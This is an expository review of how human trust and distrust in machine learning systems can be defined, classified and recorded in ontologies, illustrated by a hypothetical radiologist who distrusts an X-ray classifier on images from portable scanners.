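# Representing human trust in machine-readable form, and acting on a user's distrust

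## What it means to trust or distrust a machine learning system

A machine learning system is software that learns from examples how to classify, predict or write. People who work with such a system trust it when they expect it to be right and distrust it when they expect it to be wrong. They tend to follow a system they trust and to check, override or abandon one they distrust. A program can respond to a user's distrust only if someone has recorded it in a form the program can read, stating who distrusts what, for which purpose, how strongly and why. The concepts for describing distrust in this way come mostly from philosophy, sociology and organisational psychology, which used them to describe trust between people. Scholars disagree about how well these concepts apply to machines.

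In a hypothetical example, a radiologist uses a classifier to sort X-ray images, and she distrusts its output on images from portable scanners. The classifier is right on 90% of images from fixed scanners and 70% of images from portable ones.

### Trustor, object, goal and risk

*Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023) follows much of the philosophical literature in treating trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do something. A is the trustor, here usually the user. B is the object of trust, which may be a single answer, a dataset, a model, an explanation, an interface or the organisation behind them. The third part is the goal, and a statement about trust that omits it is of little use. For example, "the radiologist distrusts the classifier" is false when the task is reading images from fixed scanners, and it leaves open whether she expects the software to keep patients'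 data private.

Trust also requires risk. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) require that the trustor see some outcome as both undesirable and possible. A loan officer who relies on an automated credit score faces this kind of risk, since a wrong score can lead to a default. Jacovi and colleagues therefore argue that a study which asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

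Older definitions of trust agree that it involves risk. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, a survey of user studies on AI and on methods for explaining its outputs, quote two definitions that much later work has drawn on. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), writing about people in organisations, defined trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party because they expect that party to do something important, whether or not they can monitor it. Lee and See (2004), writing about automation, defined it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

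### Machines as objects of trust

Many philosophers would object that nobody can trust a classifier. Viehoff describes the most prominent accounts of trust, which define it as reliance plus something that makes sense only toward an agent, such as a belief in the other's good will or in a commitment the other has made. The stock example of reliance without trust is the people of Königsberg, who supposedly arranged part of their day around Immanuel Kant's punctual walks. A classifier, like a vacuum cleaner, has no good will and makes no commitments, so on these accounts talk of trusting one is either a metaphor or a mistake about what it is.

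Competing accounts do not require the trusted thing to be an agent. Nguyen holds that to trust something is to rely on it without questioning whether it is reliable, so a person can trust a rope or the ground. Nickel, writing about medical AI, holds that a person trusts a system by giving it discretion over something of value and expecting it to serve its purpose. On this account, the designer is to blame if the system fails.

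Viehoff does not settle which concept is best, but he points to a drawback of the narrow one that the debate has overlooked, which is that it limits people's ability to distrust things that are not agents. The radiologist's distrust, for example, amounts to a claim about error rates that a colleague could check. Treating her distrust as a figure of speech, as the narrow concept does, would discard that claim.

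The dispute does affect how trust should be recorded, because distrust of a model is different from distrust of its maker. When someone trusts a model because they trust its developer, Jacovi and colleagues treat this as trust between people, by proxy, and leave it outside their theory. So if someone doubts a classifier because of the company that sells it, the record needs an entry with the company as the object of distrust.

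### Attitude, act and property

Reliance means acting on a system's output, whatever one's attitude to it. (Jacovi and colleagues instead use the word for dependence on things to which nobody attributes intent, such as a stool.) Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. In 1994 experiments cited by Visser and colleagues, Lee and Moray found that operators did not use automation when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. Conversely, the radiologist might expect the classifier to be only 70% accurate on portable images and still reasonably follow it if she expected to do worse on her own.

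Trustworthiness is a property of the trusted object: whether it does what the trustor trusts it to do. In the 1995 account, a person's trustworthiness consists of ability, benevolence and integrity. Trustworthiness influences trust but does not determine it. Visser and colleagues note that people often trust untrustworthy models and that even the best model will not win everyone's trust. They also cite a meta-analysis which found that the trustor's expertise and personality were significant predictors of trust in AI.

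Trust is calibrated when it is high where the system is trustworthy and low where it is not. A user's trust can therefore match the system's average accuracy and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose the hospital takes equal numbers of images on fixed and portable scanners, so the classifier is right 80% of the time overall. A radiologist who put 80% confidence in every output would match the average, but would trust the classifier too little on images from one type of scanner and too much on images from the other.

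Over-reliance is accepting a system's wrong outputs, and under-reliance is rejecting its right ones. Out of 100 portable images, a radiologist who accepts every output accepts 30 wrong ones, but if she rejects every output, she rejects 70 right ones. She can be right to distrust the system on portable images as a class and still not know which outputs to reject.

Distrust also differs from a lack of trust because, according to Jacovi and colleagues, it includes a belief, whereas someone who only lacks trust has no settled expectation either way. A radiologist on her first day with the classifier may simply lack trust, in which case she needs information more than an answer to an objection she has not made.

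### Trust as the expectation that a contract will hold

Jacovi and colleagues base their account on contracts, meaning any stated or unstated commitments about how a system will behave. Possible contracts include accuracy, privacy, equal treatment of different groups and resistance to attack, and they suggest the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI as a source of more. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can maintain it. A person trusts the model to that contract if she perceives it as trustworthy to the contract and accepts vulnerability to what the model does. She distrusts it if she perceives it as untrustworthy to the contract and therefore does not accept that vulnerability. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, adds context to the definition, so that each statement of trust specifies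 a person, a machine, a contract and a context.

The clause about vulnerability causes problems when a person has no choice about using the system. If the hospital requires the radiologist to work from the classifier's output, she bears the risk even if she expects the classifier to be wrong, so the definition, read literally, does not count her as distrusting it. It is more useful to count any negative expectation as distrust and to record separately whether the person relies on the system.

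Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in the contract "the model is correct" depends less on the model's overall score than on whether the user has access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Scanner type is one such pattern. Their example is a model that chooses between two classes and is right half the time, no better than chance, which most people would say nobody should trust. If its errors follow a pattern, and an explanation shows the user which kinds of case it tends to get right, the user can anticipate when to believe it, even though its accuracy has not changed.

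In this account, trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether a change in the model's ability to keep the contract could change the user's trust. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, but a user who trusts the model because of its interface would go on trusting it if the model got worse. Her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent and never fails.

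Warranted trust can arise in two ways:

- **Intrinsic.** The user understands how the model actually reasons, and the reasoning matches her prior idea of how such a decision should go. The human parallel is a doctor who cites respectable studies. A simple, readable model is not enough, since a layperson with no idea of what sound reasoning looks like in the field has nothing to compare it with.
- **Extrinsic.** The user sees how the model behaves, as patients come to trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Her evidence may be an expert's opinion, the model's record in service or its score on a test set. Both the model and the evaluation have to be trustworthy, and the test cases have to resemble the cases she will meet.

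The radiologist's distrust could have either cause. She might learn that the classifier bases its output on a text label that portable scanners print in the corner of the image, which is not a sound basis for reading an X-ray. Or she might have counted its mistakes. The extrinsic condition also explains why a supplier's 90% test score need not change her mind. If the test set contained only images from fixed scanners, the score is no evidence of how well the classifier works on images from portable scanners.

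Miller sets the user's attitude against the system's trustworthiness in a two-by-two table:

| | System trustworthy to the contract | System not trustworthy to the contract |
|---|---|---|
| **User trusts it** | Warranted trust | Unwarranted trust |
| **User distrusts it** | Unwarranted distrust | Warranted distrust |

Miller acknowledges that the table is a simplification, and filling it in from data raises two difficulties. First, trust or distrust is warranted only if the system's actual trustworthiness causes it, but the cells record only whether the two match. A radiologist who distrusts the classifier on portable images because she dislikes the supplier lands in the "warranted distrust" cell by luck, and an improved classifier would not change her mind. This is a good reason to record why people distrust a system as well as whether they do. Second, the columns need an accuracy threshold,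 because the classifier keeps its contract on fixed scanners and breaks it on portable ones only if the hospital demands an accuracy between 70% and 90%. Miller accepts that trust is also a matter of degree, perhaps better expressed as a probability.

### One scale or two

If trust comes in degrees, distrust may be the bottom of the same scale, or it may be a second quantity with its own scale. *Revisiting the Foundations of Organizational Distrust* (Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki, 2017) sorts the literature into three models, and each implies a different way of storing the attitude. The encodings below are illustrative.

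| Model | What a program would store | New user, no experience | User with strong reasons both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scale; low trust is distrust | One number from 0 to 1 | A low or middling number, which reads as some distrust | A middling number |
| One scale with a neutral middle | One number from −1 to 1 | 0 | About 0 |
| Two separate scales | Two numbers from 0 to 1 | Trust 0, distrust 0 | Trust 0.8, distrust 0.8 |

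The case for separate scales for trust and distrust goes back to *Trust and distrust* (Lewicki, McAllister and Bies, 1998), which proposed that a person can trust and distrust the same partner at once. A later review, *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006), restates the idea, defining trust as a confident positive expectation about another's conduct and distrust as a confident negative one, and holding that the two can vary independently. Low trust appears as hesitancy, and high distrust as fear and vigilance. When both are low, it is usually because the parties know little about each other. When both are high, people cooperate but keep watch. In one field study, for example, Italian journalists cultivated politicians as sources but checked what they said before printing it.

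Schoorman, Mayer and Davis objected in 2007 that if trust and distrust are opposites, treating them as separate constructs adds little. The distinction matters more in practice than this objection suggests. Guo and colleagues point out that if trust and distrust have separate scales, measures that rebuild trust may leave distrust unchanged. For example, a system that responded to the radiologist's doubts by showing its excellent record on fixed scanners might raise her general trust in it without reducing her distrust of it on portable images.

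The evidence leans toward separate scales for trust and distrust, but it is thin. Visser and colleagues report studies of online banking and online shopping in which trust and distrust coexisted as distinct attitudes, and one in which a recommender system performed better when it predicted distrust as well as trust. They also describe a 2008 re-analysis by Spain, Bustamante and Bliss of the most common questionnaire on trust in automation. Five of its 12 items concern distrust, and researchers often reverse those scores and add them to the rest. The re-analysis supported two related factors rather than one, but the distrust items are also worded differently from the others, and people may be responding to the wording. Visser and colleagues concede that few researchers have tried to test the two-dimensional view, and that much of the work on it repeats common-sense assumptions.

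Much of the disagreement also shrinks once the goal is explicit. The 2006 review gives the example of a spouse whom one trusts with the children but not with the sports car, and says the right reply to "do you trust this person?" is "to do what?". A record that names the goal and the context would have two entries here, and a single scale would suffice for each. The same applies to the radiologist and her two kinds of scanner. A single scale cannot represent mixed feelings about one goal in one context, as when she has seen the classifier catch things she missed on portable images and also miss things she found obvious.

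The designer of a data format has to decide how many numbers an entry contains and what an empty or middling value means. Two fields preserve more information than one, because a program can combine them into a single score but cannot recover them from it. But a second field is useful only if someone can fill it with a meaningful value, and Visser and colleagues found no independent validation of the separate trust and distrust scale that they recommend as a starting point. A defensible minimum is a single scale for each goal and context, with a distinct value for "no expectation yet". Without that value, the format could store 0.5 for both the newcomer and the torn expert.

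### The order of the work

Acting on a user's distrust starts with finding out what she distrusts and why. Someone then has to choose a vocabulary and record the distrust in it, and a program has to estimate its strength from what she says and does, and revise the estimate as she gains experience. The system can then choose whether to change its answer or stand by it, show different evidence or a different explanation, correct the model, or pass the decision to a person. The aim should not always be to restore trust, since some distrust is worth keeping. The last step is to test whether the response helped, using validated measures of trust.

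## Identifying what the user distrusts and why

A program cannot act on the remark "I don't trust this" until it knows what "this" refers to and what the user thinks is wrong with it. If a radiologist doubts a classifier's output for one image, a colleague can read that image again. If she doubts the classifier's training images, someone has to examine those instead. Similarly, error rates might address a worry about accuracy, but they are irrelevant if she thinks the supplier is selling patients' data.

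Van den Elzen, Andrienko and colleagues write in *The Flow of Trust* (2023) that current applications give users no way to express what they distrust or why. They argue that asking for a rating from low to high would not be enough, because people need to know the reasons for a rating before they can react to it, and because a user may trust some parts of an object more than others.

Their example is a model for scheduling flights over Europe. Controllers can safely handle only a limited number of flights per hour in each sector of airspace, so the model delayed flights until no sector was over its limit. The developers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and they treated each flight as an agent that decides how long to wait. Nobody could read the resulting neural network directly, so they built a second model out of decision trees to explain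 the first. Some of the trees were 35 levels deep. The aviation specialists who tried the system did not trust it, and the project turned up several separate problems:

- The developers had converted the flight plans into numerical features that the specialists found hard to understand, and had not properly justified their choice of features.
- Treating flights as agents did not match the way the specialists reasoned. Treating the sectors as agents might have worked better.
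- The explanations were too long, and they did not show why the model had delayed one flight and not another.
- The specialists had no good way to check whether the delays were longer than necessary.

They concluded they could not adopt the model. A single low score would have hidden the differences between these problems. Shorter explanations might have helped with the third problem, but only a comparison with better schedules could have shown whether the delays were too long.

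### What the user might distrust

Several groups have listed the parts of a machine learning system that a person might distrust. They drew mostly on their own experience and earlier literature, and they divide the system into parts differently.

Broderick, Gelman and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning*, follow an analysis from its purpose down to its code and identify four steps at which trust can break down:

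1. The analysts turn a real-world goal into a goal for the data they have. Trust fails here if results from that data do not carry over to the place and time of the decision.
2. They turn that goal into a mathematical problem. Trust fails if the problem does not capture what people wanted to know.
3. They choose an algorithm to solve the problem. Trust fails if the algorithm does not actually solve it.
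4. They run the algorithm as code. Trust fails if the code has bugs.

The scheme is conceptual, and its inventors illustrate it with their own analyses. It covers only the quality of decisions, so it excludes worries about privacy and security.

One of their cases is an analysis of microcredit, meaning small loans in developing countries. Policymakers wanted to know whether wider access to these loans does good overall, and the analysis combined randomised trials of seven lending programmes, each in a different country. The first step involved many choices. All seven trials recorded business profits, but only five recorded household consumption, and fewer still looked at outcomes such as community health. Someone had to decide whether a goat in rural Mexico counts as consumption or as an investment. The analysis also had to use past trials to inform a future policy.

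At the second step, the analysis used a linear model that estimated each country's effect partly from the other countries' data, and focused on the average effect. An average can be positive even if only a few borrowers gain and some lose. A policymaker who wants to know whether most people benefit therefore has reason to distrust the result, and more data of the same kind would not remove that reason.

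The third step approximated the answer by drawing random samples. The approximation becomes exact if the method runs for long enough, but there is usually no guarantee of how accurate it is after a given time. The analysts used a well-tested software package for the fourth step, so a bug was more likely to be in their own scripts for preparing the data.

Any of the four steps could account for the classifier's 70% accuracy on portable images, and the radiologist would see the same wrong outputs in each case. The developers might have collected too few portable images. They might have trained the classifier to reproduce the wording of old radiology reports, when the hospital cares about what illness the patient turned out to have. The training algorithm might have stopped before it reached a good solution, or the code might be shrinking portable images incorrectly.

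Developers can be in a similar position. When one of Broderick's co-authors worked with *The Economist* on a forecast of the 2020 US presidential election, some of the predicted ranges looked implausible. The forecasters traced them to the second step, specifically to flawed assumptions about how results in different states vary together. They noticed some of the errors only after the forecast was public.

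*The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 200 papers on visualization tools, lists five levels: the raw data, the processed data (including labels and features), the learning method, the trained model, and the evaluation of the model together with users' expectations of it. The survey team drew on earlier literature, their own discussions and a questionnaire with 27 respondents. Nearly all the respondents had studied computer science or a related subject, so the levels reflect what specialists want to inspect.

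One participant's answer influenced the category that the survey calls source reliability. It raised a problem that a purely technical list could easily miss. The participant had worked with Parkinson's patients who wore wrist sensors, and the researchers could not easily see what the patients were doing during the recordings. The model counted movements from activities such as cutting grass as tremor.

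Van den Elzen and colleagues also have five objects, but two of theirs are processes: building the model and running it. The other three are the training data, the finished model and its output. They attach a typical user to each object, because people in different roles have different grounds for trust. An engineer might trust a model because its training converged and its test scores are high, while someone who uses the output judges it by whether it fits what they know about the subject.

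None of these lists includes the company. The simplest division that does is data, algorithm and company, which Knowles, Richards and Kroeger mention in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022). They assigned codes to publications gathered by a working group of the Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings together companies and researchers, and they give the three only as examples of what one code covered. About 37% of the publications dealt with differences between objects of trust.

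Their own list, drawn from a closer reading of the same literature, consists of the technology, the organisation behind it, and structures such as laws and oversight bodies. For the technology, they distinguish how well it works, how it works and what it is for. The last category is useful because someone can accept that a system is accurate and still object to how others use it. A nurse might believe a forecast of staffing needs but distrust a hospital that plans to use it to cut jobs.

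In *Trust in foundation models and GenAI*, McKenzie, Janowicz and Kessler (2025) arrive at almost the same three-way division for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other applications. They distinguish trust in the training data, in the model and in the people who made it. Their chapter is conceptual, written from the viewpoint of geography, and does not derive the division from what users say.

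### Why the user might distrust it

There is less work on the reasons for distrust. *Interactive Visualization for Fostering Trust in ML* (Chau, Endert and colleagues), the report of a week-long seminar held in Germany in 2022, leaves a typology of trust objects and of reasons for trust and mistrust to future research. One of the seminar's working groups did make a broad division between evidence-based trust, which rests on facts that a person can check, such as error rates, and relationship-based trust, which rests on other people. An example of the second is a driver who trusts a car because an engineer has certified it, not because the driver understands the mechanics.

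The same division applies to distrust. If the radiologist distrusts the classifier because the supplier misled the hospital about an earlier product, she may not believe the supplier's error rates, and the hospital would need figures from someone else.

The largest study of the reasons people give for distrust is *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* by Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025). They collected about 230,000 posts on generative AI from 39 Reddit forums, dating from November 2022 to June 2025. They took 37 candidate aspects of trust and distrust from the literature, and four annotators tested these on 100 posts and reduced them to 13, seven of which concern distrust. Paid online workers then labelled 2,690 posts, with five people reading each one. They decided whether a post expressed trust, distrust, both or neither, and then which aspects applied.

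The researchers used the labelled posts to choose and test language models, and the chosen models labelled the rest. GPT-5.1 did best on the four-way question, with an F1 score of 0.80. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a classifier's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds.) It labelled 41% of all posts as neither, 31% as trust, 26% as distrust and 1% as both. Its F1 score was 0.89 for distrust but only 0.24 for posts expressing both, of which it found 15%. The test set contained only about 13 such posts, so the last figure is rough. Still, it suggests that a program could misread someone like the radiologist, who trusts the classifier on fixed scanners and distrusts it on portable ones.

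The table lists the seven aspects of distrust. For each, it gives the number of posts where most human annotators chose that aspect, then the number where a language model did. A post can have several aspects.

| Aspect of distrust | Meaning in the study | Labelled posts, majority of annotators | All posts, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | Output lacks accuracy or consistency | 689 | 56,257 |
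| Incompetence | The system cannot do the task well | 563 | 42,312 |
| Unfamiliarity | The technology is new to the user | 23 | 24,469 |
| Opaqueness | Use of data lacks transparency | 114 | 24,407 |
| Deception | Output seems dishonest or invented | 159 | 23,478 |
| Dishonesty | The system breaks ethical principles that users accept | 156 | 17,631 |
| Malevolence | The system has harmful intent | 60 | 10,303 |

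Complaints about performance are the most common in both columns, and that result looks solid, but the counts for the rarer aspects look less certain. A majority of annotators marked unfamiliarity in only 23 posts, about one for every 30 marked with unreliability, whereas the language models marked nearly one for every two. The gap probably reflects how the researchers chose a model for each aspect. They picked the one that did best when a label counted as correct if at least one annotator had chosen it, and at least one annotator chose unfamiliarity in 454 posts. The last column is therefore not enough for a designer to conclude that unfamiliarity is a common reason for distrust.

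The study also separately lists six "reasons": personal experience of using AI, reports from media or experts, discussions on social media, general views of the technology, general views of the companies responsible, and the experiences of friends, family or colleagues. Personal experience accounted for most posts of every kind. Views of the companies came up more often in posts expressing distrust than in posts expressing trust.

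These six are sources of evidence. "It makes things up" describes a fault, while "I used it last week" describes how the person came to believe the fault exists. A record of distrust needs both, because the fault determines what somebody should look into and the source helps show whether the distrust is warranted. A user who has seen the errors herself has better grounds for distrust than one who has only heard that AI makes mistakes.

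Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, studied hospital staff, who have more at stake in a wrong answer than most people on Reddit. Their prototype forecast care demand and staff absences on a hospital ward over the next 30 days and suggested changes to the shift plan, such as giving a nurse the day off when a shift would be overstaffed. Sixteen employees (12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses) tried it while thinking aloud.

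The researchers identified "stakes-driven distrust", in which people are wary because of the consequences an error would have. One participant described how blind reliance on the system could spread planning errors until they affected patients' safety. The evidence for this category is slight. In the results section, the researchers count three participants who expressed this kind of distrust, and in the discussion section they mention four who were particularly aware of the consequences of errors. Another participant had no doubts. Many participants wanted a person to check every plan, but they described this as part of the job, not as distrust.

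The category is still worth keeping because it calls for a different response. Someone who wants to minimise losses will check an output whenever the probability of an error multiplied by its cost is greater than the cost of checking. If a system is wrong 1% of the time and an error costs 1,000 times as much as a check, the expected loss from skipping the check is ten times the cost of making it. A person who insists on checking may therefore already believe the system is 99% accurate, and telling her so again will not change what she does. She needs to know what happens if the output is wrong and who would catch the mistake.

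The nurse study also gives reason to be cautious about people's stated reasons. Several participants said that explanations had raised their trust in the advice, or would do so. Yet the participants as a group accepted an average of 4.44 of six suggestions without explanations and 4.50 with them. A study of 16 people could miss a modest effect, but the result suggests that a lack of explanations was not why they did not accept the other suggestions.

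Participants could also be mistaken about what they distrusted. When the prototype showed a shaded band around each forecast to indicate uncertainty, their average confidence in their decisions was 3.94 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.00 when it showed only the forecast. Many misread the band. When asked which day was the most uncertain, they pointed to where the band was highest instead of where it was widest. A user who complains about the forecast after seeing such a display may be reacting to the display.

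### What each kind of distrust calls for

The following table is an original, untested synthesis of these typologies. The rows are objects of distrust. The first column of complaints combines unreliability with incompetence, the second combines opaqueness with unfamiliarity, and the third covers deception, dishonesty and malevolence. The last comes from the nurse study. Each cell contains the information needed to respond.

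| Object | "It is wrong" | "I can't tell how it works" | "It doesn't serve my interests" | "A mistake would cost too much" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | A second opinion on the case; the error rate on similar cases | The parts of the input that affected the answer | Any outside influence on the answer, such as advertising | The harm if this answer is wrong; who can check it in time |
| Data | How people collected and labelled it; how many cases resemble the user's | Sources, dates and exclusions | Whose data it is and whether they consented | Dangerous conditions that are rare or missing in the data |
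| Goal of the system | Whether the quantity it predicts is the one the user needs | A plain statement of what the output means | Who chose the goal and who gains from it | How the system weighs a missed case against a false alarm |
| Model and code | Error rates for each kind of case; results of software tests | The features that matter most across many cases | An audit by outsiders | The worst known failures and the safeguards against them |
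| Explanation or display | Whether the explanation matches what the model computes | A legend, a worked example or a simpler display | What the display leaves out or plays up | Common misreadings and their consequences |
| Organisation | Its record of finding and fixing faults | Its policies and a person to contact | Its contracts, funding and use of data | Who is liable and how to report harm |

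The table omits the source of the user's belief because it could apply to any cell. The source affects who should provide the information more than what the information should be. For instance, a user whose distrust comes from the company's reputation may want an independent body to supply the error rates.

The radiologist would say that the classifier is wrong on portable images, which she knows from her own work. Her complaint belongs in the first cell of the row for the model and its code, so she needs error rates for each kind of case. The hospital can supply these by scoring the classifier separately on images from each type of scanner, and the figures of 90% and 70% would support her complaint.

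She may also belong in a second cell. Hospitals often use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to move, and a missed collapsed lung can be fatal. If that is part of her worry, error rates aren't enough, and the hospital should also tell her who rereads the portable images and how soon.

Suppose an engineer then finds that only 5% of the training images came from portable scanners. The fault now appears to lie in the data, which she never mentioned. Changing the object in her record to match would attribute to her a belief she does not hold, so the object she named and the cause the engineer found should be separate entries. The hospital needs the object to know what to tell her, and the cause to know what to repair.

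### How well the categories hold up

Some of the categories overlap. In the Reddit study, about two thirds of the posts labelled as unreliability or incompetence had both labels. This does little harm, since both complaints should be answered with evidence about errors. The overlap between deception and unreliability is more of a problem. The definition of deception includes hallucination, meaning output that the system has made up, so an invented reference could get either label. Deception concerns the character of the system or its makers, while unreliability concerns the system's error rate, so the two labels lead to different columns of the table.

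The levels in the visualization survey also overlap. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues assign an issue that fits several levels to the lowest one, because faults in the data spread to everything built on it. This rule suits an engineer looking for a cause, but not a record of what the user thinks, because it would move complaints about outputs down to the data even if the user was not thinking of the data.

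It is also doubtful that people without technical training can say which part of a system they distrust. McKenzie and colleagues point out that trusting a language model is different from trusting a chatbot a company has built on it. They have non-technical users in mind, but do not test whether those users make the distinction. One of the sample posts in the Reddit study suggests that some do not. Its writer asks why GPT-4, a model, no longer follows instructions, then complains that ChatGPT, a product, misinterprets simple prompts. The cause could have been a new version of the model or a change to the product around it, and the writer had no way of knowing which.

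Distrust of the technology is also hard to separate from distrust of the company. Knowles and colleagues cite research in which people who lost trust in an algorithm also lost trust in the organisation behind it. If distrust spreads this way, a user who blames the company may have first lost trust because of a bad answer, and asking only for her current opinion would not reveal that.

Trained coders also have trouble. In the Reddit study, the annotators' agreement on whether a post expressed trust, distrust, both or neither was 77%. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.42, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The average agreement of 82% reported for the 13 aspects has no such correction, so it probably overstates how well the annotators agreed. The researchers discarded posts on which no three annotators agreed, and all five agreed on only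 a quarter of the rest. The language models were therefore tested on the clearer cases, and a program reading ordinary messages from users would probably do worse.

The nurse study had the same difficulty with much less text. Four researchers coded some of the interviews independently, aiming for at least 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance. They scored between 0.44 and 0.62. After they revised their definitions, they scored between 0.42 and 0.55, so they simplified the categories and coded interviews together until they had a shared understanding. Their codes covered much more than distrust, but the result gives little reason to think that one person or program could sort such remarks reliably.

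These problems are less serious if the program asks the user for facts and lets someone else assign the categories. Van den Elzen and colleagues suggest letting people mark the outputs they do not trust, as a flight scheduler might mark flights with too much delay. A program could then ask what the user expected instead, how she knows, and what would happen if the output were wrong. The radiologist can answer these questions without knowing anything about training data. Whoever assigns her complaint to a cell can choose more than one, and should keep her own words in case the choice is wrong.

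## Recording trust and distrust in an ontology

Suppose a hospital has asked the radiologist what she expected from the classifier, how she knows it is wrong and what harm an error would do. It could reduce her answers to a rating, say 2 out of 5. It could average forty such ratings, but no program could tell from them which people distrust the classifier only on portable images, or which have seen errors and which have only heard of them. If the supplier released a new version, nobody could tell which ratings still applied.

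An ontology is a formal vocabulary of classes, relations and constraints that software can process. In a trust ontology, "trustor", "intention" and "capability belief" might be classes linked by defined relations, so that a program can search each part of an attitude separately. The hospital could then list everyone who distrusts the classifier on portable images because they have seen it make errors themselves. It could also pool its records with another hospital's if both used the same vocabulary.

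### Earlier vocabularies

Much of the early work was part of the Semantic Web, an effort to publish data on the web in a form that programs can interpret. Its basic format, RDF, records information as statements with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "Alice trusts Bob". OWL, the Web Ontology Language, adds ways to define classes and relations and to reason with them.

In 2003 Golbeck, Parsia and Hendler extended a vocabulary for describing people and their friends so that users could rate their trust in one another from 1 (distrusts completely) to 9 (trusts absolutely), in general or on a given topic. Distrust was the bottom of the trust scale, and the vocabulary had no way to record the reasons for a rating.

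A single number also doesn't show what one party trusts the other for. Ding and Finin (2004), in *Weaving the Web of Belief into the Semantic Web*, recorded this for software agents that exchange information, using a nested statement that agent A trusts that agent B has a certain property with respect to a certain subject. They distinguished three properties. B is knowledgeable if it knows most of what there is to know about the subject, honest if it believes what it tells others, and believable if A can safely adopt what B tells it. A car dealer may be knowledgeable about cars without being believable, and an honest child may believe and report that 1 + 1 = 3.

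In *Conceptual model of trust and access control for the "NeOn Scenario"*, Dzbor, Rajpathak and colleagues (2008) wanted to let people who use or edit ontologies state what they trust. One of their cases was AGROVOC, an agricultural thesaurus whose editors had different kinds of expertise. A colleague might trust an editor's changes to one part of the thesaurus but distrust that editor's changes to another.

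Their model has two features that are useful for recording distrust. The first is that a statement about trust can come from a source other than the trustor. In one of their examples, an algorithm generates the statement that John trusts Jim at a level of 60%, based on the books they have written together. Similarly, if a system infers the radiologist's distrust from the outputs she overrides, the system is the source of that statement, and she might disagree with it.

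An OWL relation connects only two things, but trust involves a trustor, an object, a goal, a degree and more. Dzbor and colleagues therefore represent each case of trust as a separate item, called a situation, and link all these elements to it. They also advise including the context, because without it other people have little basis for deciding whether to accept the statement of trust.

### Trust as an intention and a set of beliefs

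*ONTrust*, by Amaral, Sales and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed of these vocabularies. In their own comparison with ten earlier models, it is the only one that covers both the evidence about the trusted party and the trustor's state of mind. They built it on the Unified Foundational Ontology, which gives general definitions of objects, events, beliefs and commitments, and they published it as a set of diagrams with an implementation in OWL.

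The basic concept is ground trust, a mental state of the trustor that consists of an intention and a set of beliefs about the trustee (the object of trust). Beliefs alone do not amount to trust. A mother may believe that a babysitter is good with children, but she trusts the babysitter to look after her own children only if she intends to have someone do so. An intention can have several parts. Someone who trusts an airline to get him to his holiday safely and comfortably intends to travel, to be safe and to be comfortable. A record that lists these parts separately can show which of them he has doubts about.

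The beliefs are of three kinds:

- **Capability beliefs.** The trustor believes the trustee can do what she needs. The radiologist might believe that the classifier can tell a collapsed lung from a healthy one.
- **Vulnerability beliefs.** The trustor believes the trustee's weaknesses will not stop it from doing so. She might believe that the text portable scanners print on an image will not mislead the classifier.
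- **Intention beliefs.** If the trustee is an agent, the trustor also believes that it intends to do what she needs. She might believe that the supplier means to keep patients' data private.

The trustee can be a person, a tool, a rule or an institution, as in the broader of the philosophical concepts of trust.

*The Many Facets of Trust*, by Baratella, Amaral and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the ontology that adds a fourth place to the usual three-part relation: x trusts y for goal g in situation s. Its example is a tennis fan who trusts Roger Federer to play well at Wimbledon but not at Roland Garros. The player and the goal are the same, but Wimbledon's grass and Roland Garros's clay call for different capabilities. The radiologist likewise has the same goal for every image, and only the type of scanner changes.

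### Kinds of trust

Amaral and colleagues define the other kinds of trust by adding conditions to the definition of ground trust. The examples below apply their definitions to the scanner case.

| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ground trust | An intention, plus beliefs about the trustee's capabilities and vulnerabilities | The radiologist trusts the classifier on images from fixed scanners |
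| Social trust | Ground trust in an agent, with a belief about its intentions | She trusts a colleague to reread portable images |
| Weak trust | Social trust, plus a belief that the trustee has a commitment to the goal | She assumes the colleague has taken on this duty |
| Strong trust | Weak trust, plus knowledge of an explicit commitment in an agreement | The colleague has signed a rota |
| Institution-based trust | Ground trust in a social system, such as the law or money | She trusts the system for approving medical devices |
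| Trusted delegation | At least weak trust, where the trustor hands the goal over to the trustee | She leaves the rereading to the colleague |

People can also delegate without trust. A driver whose car has broken down in a remote area may pay a stranger in advance to fix it because he has no other choice. A hospital rule that makes the radiologist work from the classifier's output could put her in a similar position.

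Baratella and colleagues classify failures by the kind of trust involved. A failure is frustration when the trustee made no commitment, weak betrayal when the trustor had reason to assume one, and strong betrayal when the trustee had made one explicitly. They add that a trustor can wrongly believe that someone has broken a commitment. If the supplier's contract promised 90% accuracy on every type of scanner, the classifier's 70% accuracy on portable images would be a breach, and the hospital could demand a remedy. Without such a promise, the radiologist would have the same reason to distrust the classifier but no claim against anyone.

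A classifier cannot make a promise, so Amaral and colleagues attribute a product's commitments to the person or organisation behind it. They cite an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a discount. The airline tried to avoid blame by treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible.

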